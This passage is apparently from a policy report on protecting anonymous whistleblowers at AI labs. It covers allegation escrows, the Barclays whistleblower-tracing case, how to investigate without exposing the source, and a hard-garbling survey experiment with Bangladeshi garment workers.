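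Kuykendall and colleagues proposed WhoToo in 2019 to address weaknesses they found in Callisto's cryptographic design. For example, a dishonest user could submit accusations under invented identities, and one of the servers could see when each person made an accusation. WhoToo spreads the work over several servers, and as long as not too many of them are corrupt, each can see only the total number of accusations in the system. Its "quorum" is the matching threshold, which is set separately from the number of servers needed to open a report.

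Callisto has an advantage over Psst because it matches reports by the attacker's name, which is precise. Two people at an AI lab might describe the same skipped test in different terms. But WhoToo and the design by Arun and colleagues also reveal the reporters' names to a counsellor or an authority once there is a match, whereas a Psst depositor can stay anonymous to the lawyers throughout.

### How often a second report arrives

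The engineer's report concerns something that only eight people know. Suppose each of them, independently, has a 15% chance of making a deposit. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 73%

The chance that exactly one does is 8 × 0.15 × 0.85⁷, or about 38%, so the chance of two or more is 34%. When somebody makes a deposit, the report stays sealed slightly more than half the time because no second one arrives.

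From the engineer's position, the odds are better. Once they have made a deposit, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the other seven will too. The figures differ because a case with four depositors counts once in a tally of cases but four times in a tally of people. The tally of cases matters more to the public, which needs somebody to act on the skipped test.

An escrow can still be worthwhile if it persuades more people to report. A channel that acts on the first report would also have a 34% chance of receiving one if each of the eight had about a 5% chance of using it. The escrow therefore has to roughly triple people's willingness to report before it reveals more cases than an ordinary channel. It might do so where staff are frightened, but nobody appears to have measured this.

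Raising the matching threshold to three cuts the chance of a match to 11%. Yet Arun and colleagues argue that someone accusing their employer may need far more support than Callisto's single match, since having one or two allies "may not be much better than being alone". In their design, each reporter chooses their own threshold. If three people choose two, three and five, nothing opens, because the third wants five reports. If a fourth person then chooses three, every report opens except the one with a threshold of five. This is fairer to cautious people, but on a team of eight, a report with a threshold of five would almost never open.

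People on the same team don't decide independently. Suppose that half the time the team is too fearful for anyone to make a deposit, and the other half of the time each person has a 30% chance of making one. The average chance per person is still 15%. At least one deposit now arrives in only 47% of cases, but a second arrives in 37%, so about a fifth of cases with a deposit stay sealed, compared with half when people decide independently. An escrow should work best where a whole team is worried about the same thing, and worst for the person who has noticed something that colleagues have missed or accepted.

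### When waiting is dangerous

An escrow is a poor choice for reporting an urgent danger. In the engineer's case, the public would keep using the untested model while the escrow holds the report until a matching one arrives, which may never happen.

Psst makes waiting for a match optional. The engineer can ask for an immediate consultation, which Psst aims to arrange within five days, or contact the legal team on Signal if that is too slow. The lawyers might suggest a regulator, a journalist or a safer way to word the report. Depositors who first chose to wait can also change their minds.

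The engineer, however, may not know that the matter has become urgent. If the lab announces that it will release the model to far more people next month, only the engineer can connect the announcement to the sealed report, because nobody at Psst has read it. An escrow could let people set a date for the lawyers to open a report even without a match, though the engineer would then be reporting alone.

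### A fake second report

If the manager suspects that someone has made a deposit, they can submit a false concern and see whether it matches. Kuykendall and colleagues give an example in which a match requires three accusations. A man who wants to know whether anyone has accused him submits two against himself. If the system then contacts him about a match, he knows that someone else had already accused him.

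WhoToo makes everybody register with an official identity, so one person can't pose as two. The man could still ask two friends to accuse him, but the system would reveal their names after a match, and they might face punishment. Arun and colleagues consider every allegation escrow vulnerable to this attack and rely on the same deterrent. In their system, a fake report can detect only reports that would open at the same time as the fake, which guards against someone who picks a very high threshold to avoid exposure.

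This deterrent conflicts with anonymity. An escrow that can unmask a manager who files a fake report can also unmask the engineer. Proof of employment doesn't stop the fake report, because the manager works at the lab. One-time tags would stop the manager from counting as several people, but with a matching threshold of two, one fake report is enough to match a real one.

Trapp expects the lawyers or journalists who read the matched reports to filter out spurious ones. Psst's lawyers talk to each depositor separately, so the manager would not receive the engineer's text. But if the manager has asked Psst to get in touch only after a match, a message from its lawyers would confirm that there was one. Because only eight people know about the problem, that is a strong hint about who filed the other report. The lawyers could reduce this danger by describing the second report to the first depositor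 before they reply to the second. The engineer might recognise the manager's version of events and ask them not to reply.

Timing can also reveal who made a deposit. An operator who sees a deposit arrive the day after an argument at the lab may guess what it is about. Arun and colleagues have the servers file meaningless reports at random times to hide the real ones, and want users to register long before having anything to report.

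### Tags that match too much or too little

An automatic escrow compares tags, so its usefulness depends on how specific they are. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Arun and colleagues, requires identical tags because this rule is simple and robust, and because a false match would open reports too early.

"AI safety" is too broad a tag for an AI company. If 60 people on other teams each have a 2% chance of depositing an unrelated safety concern, there is a 70% chance that at least one will, so a false match is about as likely as a true one from the engineer's seven colleagues. After a false match, the recipient would open the report on the skipped test together with, for example, a complaint about how a chatbot treats teenagers, and the engineer would still have no ally. A recipient who is a lawyer can tell the engineer what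 happened, but a journalist might start asking the lab questions.

Narrow tags can instead keep related reports from matching. The engineer might choose "biosecurity evaluation" while a colleague who saw the same launch review chooses "false records". Both reports would stay sealed, although together they would make a strong case. Narrow tags also reveal more to anyone who can read them.

Drop-down lists help by making people choose from the same words, and a lab-specific list could include categories such as "required test not run". A system could also let people attach several tags and accept a match on any of them, though this would bring back some false matches.

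Gibson has sketched a version of the safe in which a language model, running on a closed system, would compare the full text of the deposits. It could match "the biosecurity figures are copied" with "we never ran the test" when both describe the same event. No human would read a report before a match, but the model would read them all, so the reporter would need some way to know that it doesn't keep the reports or show them to anyone. Secure hardware could provide much of that assurance, although a model large enough to compare reports well may be hard to fit inside it. The model could also make mistakes that the engineer can't predict, whereas identical tags always match.

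## Investigating an anonymous report without exposing the source: the Barclays case

An investigator who receives the engineer's report has to check whether it is true without exposing the engineer. Even a company with a clear policy can get this wrong. In 2016 the British bank Barclays had a dedicated whistleblowing team and a rule protecting anonymous reporters, yet its chief executive, Jes Staley, twice told the bank's security staff to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

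### Two letters about a senior hire

The *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recounts the events that led it to fine Staley. On 21 June 2016, a board member received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The letter made personal allegations about an executive Barclays had recently hired, questioned the hiring process and criticised how Staley had dealt with the same issues at a previous employer.

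The letter reached the bank's Compliance department that day, and the whistleblowing team opened a case. Staley also had a copy by 23 June, when colleagues asked him to address the board about it. The same day he emailed it to a friend outside the bank who had worked with both him and the new executive.

A second letter with similar concerns arrived at a New York office on 24 June. It was signed "Concerned FIGers", according to Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*. FIG was the Financial Institutions Group, the division the new executive had joined. The signature made the letter more credible, but it also pointed to one division of a bank with more than 100,000 staff.

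Staley believed both letters were malicious and came from people at his former employer. He thought the whistleblowing policy didn't protect the first author, because it covered only employees and "John Q. Public" claimed to be a shareholder. The whistleblowing team treated reports from inside and outside the bank alike, partly because it is hard to tell whether an anonymous author is an employee. The FCA also pointed out that the letters were so similar that a search for the first author could lead to the people who wrote the second.

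### How the search went

The FCA's chronology of the search runs from late June to early August:

- On 28 June, Staley asked Group Security to identify the first letter's author. Security asked colleagues in the United States what their contacts could do with a letter and an envelope.
- On 29 June, senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal affairs, advised Staley not to try to identify the authors. He accepted this, and the whistleblowing team told Security to stop.
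- On 8 July, Compliance told Staley by phone that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing report.
- On 11 July, he told Security that he had clearance, and the search resumed.
- On 27 July, the American contacts supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage.
- On 3 August, Security told Staley that it could not identify the author or obtain video footage of the purchase.

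The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises the bank's New York branch, issued its own order in December 2018. According to Hamblin's account of the order, a Barclays analyst got the postage details with help from a US postal inspector. The inspector was told that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity", but not that it concerned a hiring decision. The analyst had suitable contacts because Barclays had temporarily assigned him to an outside cybersecurity organisation that included law enforcement agents (Cooley and Robinson, 2019, *New York Issues Whistleblower Guidance to All DFS-Regulated Institutions*). A company may therefore be able to obtain an outsider's records without a subpoena.

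The search failed, but not because of the bank's rules. Security already knew when and where somebody had bought the postage, and a usable recording from the counter might have shown the buyer's face.

Accounts differ on how clearly Compliance warned Staley in July. The FCA accepted that he had misunderstood the phone call, though it blamed him for not checking. KYC360's *New Lessons from the Barclays Whistleblowing Case* (2019), which summarises the New York order, reports that the head of the whistleblowing team explicitly reminded him not to pursue the authors. According to Hamblin, Compliance kept no written record of this warning. A two-line e-mail after the call would have made a misunderstanding much less likely.

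In May 2018, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, each set a fine of 10% of Staley's relevant annual income and reduced it by 30% because he settled early. The fines totalled £642,430. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. The BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach* reports that Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 and that New York fined the bank $15 million. The whistleblowing team never substantiated the allegations, so the regulators were protecting people's ability to report anonymously, whether or not the letters' author was right.

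### Who had the envelope and who gave the orders

Staley could restart the search because his office had a copy of the envelope and because Security took his word that he had clearance.

An envelope can help identify who sent a letter, as metadata can for an electronic report. The author had used a false name, so the postage was the best lead. If Compliance had collected every copy on 21 June, locked away the original and given the board a summary, Staley could still have answered the directors' questions, but he would have had little with which to trace the author. KYC360 reports that the New York regulator criticised the board for failing to keep Staley out of the investigation after discussing the letter with him, but didn't fault the discussion itself.

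Hamblin reports that the head of the whistleblowing team had already told the security chief not to resume the search without express approval from Compliance. Staley then said he had clearance, and the FCA mentions no attempt by Security to check this with Compliance, which would have taken one phone call. A lab should therefore accept approval only in writing and only from the person entitled to give it, never from someone the report criticises.

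According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018), Barclays' policy also let the bank identify an anonymous whistleblower if the whistleblowing team found the allegations false and malicious. In practice, Compliance made that decision, which is a safeguard. But accused people often believe the accusation is false and malicious, as Staley did before anyone had investigated. The team eventually found the allegations "unsubstantiated", which means only that they lacked supporting evidence. A lab could drop the exception for false and malicious allegations. It would then be unable to discipline someone who invents an anonymous accusation, but it could still clear the accused person's name.

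Training might have helped, but KYC360 notes that Barclays exempted its most senior managers and directors from it. The bank also had no procedure for reports that criticised senior managers and were sent directly to them. Cooley and Robinson list the bank's later corrections, which include recognising reports that arrive outside the official channels and not passing a report to the person it accuses. Until the end of 2020, the FCA and PRA required Barclays to tell them each year about every attempt it had made to identify an anonymous whistleblower. A lab's board could require the same yearly report before any scandal occurs.

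A search for the source would probably be quicker at a lab, because the lab's security team already holds the access logs, whereas Barclays needed outside help to trace a letter sent by post.

### Assessing the risk without guessing the author

The NSW Ombudsman's *Dealing with anonymous and de-identified voluntary PIDs* (2026) tells public agencies in New South Wales, Australia, not to investigate who made an anonymous report. ("PIDs" are public interest disclosures, the local term for protected reports of wrongdoing.) The Queensland Ombudsman's *Public interest disclosure case studies* warns that such an investigation could itself amount to reprisal.

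The NSW Ombudsman calls a report "anonymous" only if the agency has no practical way to contact the person who made it. If the engineer used a two-way mailbox but gave no name, the Ombudsman would call the report "de-identified", and the agency would have to update the engineer at least every three months.

Agencies also have to assess the danger to the author and to anyone colleagues may wrongly suspect. They should consider whether someone has already complained about the problem, whether the information points to a particular person, and whether the investigation could reveal the author. This assessment seems to conflict with the rule against looking for the author, because investigators must think about who might have written the report.

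The investigator can avoid most of the conflict by asking only who might fall under suspicion. At the lab, that means all eight people who know about the skipped test. The investigator shouldn't rank them or try to rule anyone out.

Asking the human resources department to watch for unfair treatment of eight named people would reveal what the investigation was about, which makes protecting them awkward. The investigator could instead review every dismissal and poor appraisal in the research department for a year. This takes longer, but it also protects an outspoken colleague who never reported anything.

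Some managers are reluctant to take anonymous reports seriously. KYC360 reports that an influential member of Barclays' staff had made it known that people unwilling to give their names didn't deserve a hearing. The NSW Ombudsman doesn't allow an agency to refuse to investigate a report merely because it is anonymous, or to treat the author's anonymity as a sign of dishonesty.

### Who reads the original and who gets a paraphrase

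The lab could let just two people read the engineer's original words, a lead investigator and a deputy who can take over if the lead turns out to have a conflict of interest. Neither should work with the evaluation team or have helped to approve the launch. If each reader has a 2% chance of accidentally revealing something, the chance that at least one does is about 4% with two readers and 26% with 15. However, if both readers are compliance officers, they may not understand a biosecurity evaluation, and finding an outside expert could take a week.

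Everybody else should receive only what they need for their task. The report might read:

"At the planning meeting, our manager said there was no time for the bio test and told us to paste in the old numbers."

The lead investigator could turn this into an instruction for a colleague:

"Check whether the results in recent launch reviews come from tests of the models they describe."

The paraphrase leaves out the meeting, the author's relationship to the manager and the informal phrase "bio test", which colleagues might recognise. It also covers more than one model, so the person doing the check doesn't learn which entry is suspect.

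The paraphrase loses the only evidence that the manager acted deliberately. It could also introduce mistakes, so the engineer should be able to check it through the mailbox before anyone acts on it. That check would delay the investigation by a few days if the engineer visits the mailbox only once a week. The lead investigator should keep the original in a sealed file, because a court may later need to know exactly what the engineer reported.

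### Getting the records without a telling search

The investigator first needs a copy of the launch review, before the manager has any reason to correct it. Even opening the file can be risky, because many document systems show a file's owner who has viewed it. A manager who saw that a compliance officer had opened the launch review would probably guess that someone had reported it. Asking the evaluation team for the file would be even riskier.

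A lab can solve this by automatically copying every launch review to an archive that Compliance controls. The investigator can then export a year's reviews and search them offline, so no log records a search for "biosecurity". The archive costs little to run, but the lab must set it up before the first report arrives, and it creates another store of sensitive material to protect. Without an archive, the investigator could ask an IT administrator for backup copies of a whole department's files. The administrator would then know that Compliance was investigating something, but not what.

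The investigator can first compare the two models' figures. Suppose the review gives ten scores, and two similar models have a one in five chance of matching on each. If the scores are independent, all ten would match by chance about once in ten million comparisons. Real scores are related, so a chance match would be more likely than that, but a perfect match would still need explaining. The investigator can then check the lab's computing records, since a test on the new model would normally have left traces there.

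Investigators should request a document's edit history to find out who entered the copied results. They should not request its viewing history, because a record of who could have noticed the results is close to a list of people who might have reported them. However, if the manager claims that a senior officer read and approved the entry, only the viewing history may show whether the officer ever opened it. The investigator could then ask an administrator whether that officer opened the document, and receive a yes or no instead of the full log.

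### Hiding one inquiry inside a wider review

The investigation will eventually need help from people in the department. Compliance could avoid singling out the biosecurity evaluation team by reviewing four evaluation teams' records for all recent launches, using the same questions for each. The AI Office can similarly avoid singling out a team by making a broad request for documents.

How well this works depends on how often such reviews happen anyway. Let p be the chance that somebody files a report in a given quarter, and r the chance that Compliance holds a review in a quarter without a report. If Compliance always holds a review after a report, the chance that a review followed a report is

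p / (p + (1 − p)r)

Suppose p is 10%. If Compliance never holds a review without a report, everyone who sees a review knows that somebody has reported. If it also holds reviews in half of the quarters without a report, the chance that somebody has reported, given a review, is 18%. If it holds one every quarter, the chance stays at 10%, so observers learn nothing from seeing one. The manager knows there is something to report and may start at 30%. Seeing a review would raise this to 46% if Compliance holds them in half of the quarters without a report, but would leave it at 30% if Compliance holds one every quarter. Starting some reviews at random would also help, but staff would have to know about the practice and believe that Compliance follows it.

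The timing and scope of reviews matter as much as their frequency. If Compliance has never examined biosecurity results before, a review that includes them will look suspicious even if it also covers three other subjects. A lab should examine the same broad set of records each time, and a report should change only how carefully reviewers read certain pages.

Compliance shouldn't invent a reason for a review, because staff would stop trusting it if they found out. Whenever anyone asks, it can say that it never discusses what prompted a review. When the reviewers notice the copied figures, they can truthfully describe them as a finding of the review. But if the manager becomes convinced that someone reported the skipped test, there are still only eight people to suspect.

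The main drawback of waiting for the next quarterly review is that the public could keep using an untested model for almost three months. The lab could reduce the danger sooner by asking an outside organisation to test all its released models for biological-weapons risks. The results would show whether the model is dangerous, regardless of who had copied what. Testing every model costs more than testing one, but if the lab tested only the suspect model, the manager would learn what Compliance knew. If the lab has to withdraw the model immediately, it may have to accept a greater risk of exposing the engineer, and it should warn the engineer through the mailbox first.

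### Interviewing the teams

The investigator should secure the records before interviewing anyone, because people can learn from the questions what the investigator wants to know. Interviewing only the two people from the evaluation team who attended the meeting would reveal that somebody had described the meeting. Interviewing all eight people who knew about the test would be almost as bad, since nobody outside the group is supposed to know who they are.

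A safer choice is to interview all 24 members of the four teams for 45 minutes each, in random order and with the same opening questions. This takes 18 hours, while interviewing only the two people at the meeting would take an hour and a half. The interviewers should ask how each team obtains the results for a launch review and whether it has ever reused old ones. They should never ask who raised a concern or whether the interviewee has used the hotline.

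The interview also gives the engineer a second, safer way to provide evidence. If the interviewer asks everyone how the team prepared its last launch review, the engineer can describe the meeting as an ordinary witness. The manager may later learn what the engineer said in the interview, but not that the engineer filed the report. The engineer could still suffer for being candid, so witnesses need protection too.

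Engineers who are bad at hiding their feelings may find the interview harder than writing the report. It helps if the interviewer hasn't read the report, because then they can't recognise a phrase from it and react. But they may miss the importance of a passing remark about the meeting. The lead investigator can read the notes afterwards and suggest another round of questions for everybody, which adds several days.

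### Being fair to the manager

The manager deserves to know the allegation and have a chance to answer it. The NSW Ombudsman tells agencies to consider whether a report's anonymity affects if and how they can put the allegations to the accused. That effect depends on the basis for each allegation.

| Allegation | Evidence | What the manager needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| The results belong to the previous model | The two sets of figures | Both sets of figures |
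| The manager entered them | The edit history | The relevant edits |
| The manager told staff to copy them | The engineer's account of the meeting | Enough detail to dispute the account |

The investigator can put the first two allegations to the manager without mentioning a report. The third is much harder, because naming the meeting gives the manager two main suspects. But if the investigator doesn't name it, the manager can't explain that a colleague misunderstood or that the instruction came from somebody senior.

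Open questions can sometimes avoid this. The investigator can ask who decided to use the figures and when, and the manager may mention the meeting unprompted. The others who were there are then obvious witnesses, and the investigator no longer depends on the anonymous account. If neither the manager nor any other witness mentions the meeting, the investigator has to ask the engineer for permission to use what they wrote. If the engineer refuses, the lab should drop the third allegation.

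The lab can still act on the first two. It needs little proof to run a missing test, correct the launch review and require a second person to approve future results. It needs far more to dismiss the manager for deliberate deception. If the lab keeps these decisions separate, the public doesn't have to wait for an employment dispute to end before the safety fixes are made, and nobody loses their job over an accusation they never had a chance to answer. But a manager who did act deliberately may escape with a reprimand.

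### Writing to the reporter

The two-way mailbox lets the investigator ask the engineer about risks that only someone on the team would notice. The most useful question may be about the investigator's own plans:

"We intend to review launch records from four teams. Could this point to you? You don't have to explain why."

The engineer might reply that one of the four teams has already moved to another department, so a review that includes it would look odd. The investigator can then change the list before anyone sees it. But asking also tells whoever has the mailbox password what Compliance plans to do. If the "reporter" is really the manager, testing what Compliance knows, the question gives the manager time to prepare, so the investigator should secure the records before asking.

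As on a reporting form, questions about how the engineer learned of the problem should be optional. The investigator should never send a link to an internal document, because the lab's systems would record who opened it. Questions that need a quick reply are also risky, because the engineer might have to log in from work to answer them.

Besides the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, the engineer needs a short warning before interviews start, so that an invitation isn't a shock. The last message should cover whether the lab found a problem, what it will change and how to report retaliation. It should leave out the manager's punishment, because that is confidential and the engineer might repeat it by accident.

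Only the investigators should be able to write to the reporter through the mailbox. After Security at Barclays failed to identify the author, Staley asked whether there was any way to respond to them, and Security told him there wasn't. A mailbox would have given him one, and even a polite message from the chief executive could have felt like pressure to withdraw the complaint. The FCA criticised Staley for not avoiding steps that might look like such pressure.

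### Keeping leak investigations separate

A lab may be investigating leaks while it investigates a safety report. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 after an inquiry into their outside contacts. The company said the inquiry had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. Common Dreams names the three as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They deny that their outside contacts went beyond their jobs, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Wang says she opened an executive's e-mail by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch wrote the piece with Alex Turner and Psst's co-founder Amber Scorah, and all three writers argue for stronger outside checks on AI companies.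 Neither side's account mentions an anonymous report.

Leak investigators search messages, downloads and network logs, and might come across the engineer's visit to a reporting site while looking for something else. Asking them to ignore visits connected with the skipped test would reveal that Compliance had received a report about the test. The lab could instead automatically remove all visits to known reporting sites from the network log before anyone can search it. Security would then find it harder to catch a thief who sent stolen files through a hotline's upload form, but would still have the log of who had downloaded the files.

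## Hiding real reports among random ones: a factory experiment in Bangladesh

Frequent reviews can hide that somebody has reported. A lab could also add random false complaints to its records, so that nobody can be sure a particular complaint is real. Economists have worked out why both methods should encourage people to report, and have tested random false complaints in a survey of garment workers in Bangladesh.

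### Why a predictable response silences people

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse a game with three players. A principal wants to stop an agent's misconduct and relies on a monitor who may report it. In the invented case, the principal is the lab, the agent is the manager and the monitor is the engineer. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

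The manager doesn't need to see the report to make this threat. If the lab audits after every report and never otherwise, the engineer can avoid retaliation completely by keeping quiet, and the manager never has to carry out the threat. A lab that responds to every report may therefore receive none. The model has only one monitor, so an intervention identifies the source. In a team of six, an audit identifies the source almost as clearly if one member has already objected to the manager.

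Suppose the lab instead audits 60% of teams after a report and 30% of teams without one. If the manager retaliates after every audit, reporting raises the engineer's risk of retaliation from 30% to 60%, instead of from zero to 100%. The threat also becomes harder for the manager to keep up, because he would sometimes have to punish people who had kept quiet. The lab fails to act on four reports in ten, but it may still uncover more misconduct than if nobody dared to report.

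This argument depends partly on silence becoming less safe, which is uncomfortable. Until the manager gives up the threat, an engineer who says nothing can still be punished for a report they never made.

### Garbling a yes-or-no answer

Garbling applies the same idea to people's answers. Suppose the lab asks each member of the six-person evaluation team whether anyone skipped a required evaluation in the past quarter. The survey software keeps every "yes" but changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 0.2. Someone who finds a "yes" next to the engineer's name can't tell whether it came from the engineer or the software. The engineer can therefore plausibly deny having complained, but isn't anonymous, because the lab knows who took the survey.

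If the lab asks all its staff and 10% truly answer "yes", the share of recorded yeses is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Only 0.1/0.28, or 36%, of the recorded yeses are genuine. But the lab knows how often the software changes an answer, so it can still recover the true rate:

(0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.1

Garbling should make the engineer more willing to answer "yes" for two reasons. A recorded "yes" is weaker evidence against them, and answering "no" protects them less, because the software may record a "yes" anyway.

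The 36% figure applies only to an observer with no other reason to suspect the engineer. If the observer already thought there was a probability r that the engineer would say "yes", the probability that a recorded "yes" is genuine is

r / (r + (1 − r) × 0.2)

A manager who put r at 50%, perhaps because the engineer had argued for postponing the launch, would raise it to 83% after seeing a recorded "yes". A recorded "no" proves that a colleague answered "no", because the software never changes a "yes". If only the engineer answers "yes", the software will on average change one of the other five answers, so a manager who saw the records would have two suspects instead of six. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that the software changes none of the five, leaving the engineer's "yes" as the only one.

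The method developed from randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In one version, people privately roll a die, say "yes" if it lands on one or two, and otherwise answer truthfully. But a frightened person can ignore the die and say "no", and if enough people do this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Economists call this die-rolling method "soft garbling". They use "hard garbling" for methods where the software changes the answers, because respondents can't opt out.

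*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) compared the methods in laboratory experiments. Hard garbling outperformed direct questions, as predicted, but randomised response worked better than expected, and some participants made false accusations. In an earlier version, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) found that participants behaved more as predicted when they could learn from data on other people's choices. They concluded that organisations can't rely on randomised response for regular use.

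### The factory experiment

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested hard garbling with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that employs more than 25,000 people. The company's senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. More than 90% of the company's managers were men, while 81% of the workers surveyed were women.

Interviewers phoned workers from two of the company's factories outside working hours. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* dates the survey to 2021. The researchers surveyed 2,245 people, a 63% response rate. Most of the others never answered the phone. The interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year, and read out a list of specific acts for each question.

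The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of three techniques. The first was hard garbling, with a 20% chance of changing a "no" to a "yes". In the second, the interviewer chatted about family and hobbies to build trust. The third left out questions about the worker's production team and supervisor. Interviewers questioned the comparison group directly, without garbling or extra conversation, and included the questions about their team.

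Slides by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), also titled *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, reproduce the interviewers' script. Interviewers told workers in the garbled survey that a "yes" would always stay a "yes", but that "if someone responds NO, the system will sometimes record the response as YES". They guaranteed each worker that "you won't be the only person saying YES", and said that of every five workers' responses, "at least 1 will be recorded as YES". The interviewer also said that nobody "aside from me" would ever know the worker's real answer, so workers still had to trust the interviewer.

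According to an earlier version of the paper by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022), the researchers fixed the rate of changed answers at 20% in each group of ten garbled interviews, a method they call blocked garbling. They could not have kept the promise about every five responses if the software had changed each answer independently.

The table shows how much garbling increased the estimated share of workers who reported harassment, after correcting for the false yeses. The confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the 2024 slides.

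| Kind of harassment | Reported under direct questions | Increase with garbling, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 0.4 to 8.7 | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 | 0.7 to 8.1 | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 | 1.0 to 8.6 | 271% |

All three increases are statistically significant, but their sizes are uncertain. The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are especially uncertain because so few workers in the comparison group reported either. In the 2022 version, six of the 412 workers in that group reported physical harassment (1.46%) and seven reported sexual harassment (1.70%).

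Extra conversation and fewer questions about the team had no clear effect on their own. But the 2022 version, which had a slightly smaller sample, found that leaving out the team questions raised reports of physical harassment by 279%, so the newer result may not be reliable either. If the newer result holds, it might suggest that deniability matters more to workers than leaving out identifying details.

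### Doubts about the result

Besides garbling answers, the garbled survey used a script that told workers it was "safe to report an issue" and that their answers were fully protected. The direct survey's script did not, so workers may have responded to this reassurance instead of the deniability. However, VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, notes that they promised confidentiality to everyone.

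Confusion is a less likely explanation. In the 2022 version, 8.8% of workers in the garbled survey got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers changed all these workers' answers about harassment to "no", the estimated increases fell by only about one percentage point and remained statistically significant.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, still cite the 2023 estimates. They report that they replicated the main result in a survey of workers recruited outside the factories and in a later pilot, though a replication by other researchers would be more convincing. They now plan to survey 5,377 workers at three to five factories, starting in late December 2025. The survey will compare direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%, using scripts that keep the assurances as similar as possible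 across conditions.

The 1% rate is a useful test because it gives workers very little mathematical protection. If 10% of people answered "yes", 92% of recorded yeses would be genuine. If the 1% rate increased reporting as much as the 20% rate, that might mean workers value any deniability, however little, or don't understand the probabilities. The researchers also planned to ask about fatal accidents, which they can check against newspaper reports, to find out whether garbling leads people to report things that never happened.

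### Using garbled surveys at an AI lab

The Bangladesh experiment and its planned follow-up both concern factory harassment, so neither tests whether garbling would make an engineer at an AI lab more willing to report a skipped evaluation. Engineers may understand the method better than the factory workers, who had fewer than seven years of schooling on average, but they may also be quicker to suspect that the software stores their original answers. The software has to receive an answer before garbling it, so whoever runs the survey could keep a copy. Secure hardware that lets people check which program is running would help.

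The method is in some ways better suited to reporting a skipped test than to reporting harassment. All six members of the evaluation team know the test never took place, whereas the factory's victims were often isolated. Among teams where at least one worker reported threats, only 17% had a second worker who reported them. The figures for physical and sexual harassment were 14% and 8%. An escrow that waited for two matching reports would have missed most of these cases.

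An AI lab can also check a complaint without relying on anyone's testimony. According to VoxDev, garbled answers also implicate innocent people, so the company should respond with something mild, such as training or a more thorough yearly review, and investigate further before firing a manager. Auditing the evaluation team's test records would be a proportionate response to a recorded "yes" and could produce hard evidence. If all 2,000 staff have to take the survey, the engineer also won't stand out in the network log for visiting a reporting site.

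Six answers give very little information. The standard error of the estimated share of genuine yeses on such a team is about 20 percentage points, twice the 10% in the earlier example. The lab could audit every team whose recorded yeses reach some minimum, but no minimum works well when only one person makes a genuine report. The table assumes that the software changes each "no" independently.

| Recorded yeses needed for an audit | Chance of audit if nobody said "yes" | If one person did | If three people did |
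|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 34% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% | 100% |
| 4 | 2% | 6% | 49% |

With a minimum of one, the lab would never miss a genuine complaint, and the manager would learn little from an audit, but the lab would audit 74 of every 100 teams where nobody had complained. Raising the minimum to three would cut that to ten, but the lab would then miss the engineer's complaint three times out of four if no colleague also said "yes".

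Blocked garbling reduces the noise. Suppose the software reserves exactly one automatic "yes" for each team of six. If only the engineer says "yes", the team will have two recorded yeses unless the automatic one falls on the engineer, so the lab will detect the complaint five times out of six. But a manager who saw two yeses would know that at least one was genuine. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that blocked garbling protects workers less if the data leak.

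Blocking works better across a whole company. With 2,000 staff and a true rate of 10%, it would reduce the error that garbling adds to the estimate from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.3. The lab would have a good estimate of how common skipped evaluations are, but wouldn't know where they happen. Even the factory's team-level estimates were unstable. The paper's 2022 version, which assumed slightly larger teams, put the chance of a second worker reporting threats at 49%, while the 2023 version put it at 17%.

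Repeating the survey gradually removes the engineer's deniability. If the engineer says "yes" in four quarters in a row, all four records will show "yes". The software would produce four "yes" records for someone who always said "no" only 0.16% of the time. An observer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the engineer was saying "yes" would end up 99% sure. The software should therefore reuse each person's random draw while the question concerns the same launch. The lab should also give investigators only team totals.

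Garbling can't protect a detailed account or a document. The researchers asked workers who reported harassment under direct questioning whether they had also used the company's own complaint channels. They left this question out of the garbled survey because only workers who had really said "yes" could answer it, and their answers would have exposed them. In a lab, if the software changed an engineer's "no" to "yes", the engineer could not explain which launch review contained the copied results. A lab can use a garbled survey to learn where to look, but staff who want to describe a meeting or send a file need another channel.

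### Auditing teams at random

Like routine reviews, random audits can conceal that someone sent a detailed report through a hotline. But they take working time from innocent teams, and the lab has to resist auditing only where it expects to find something.

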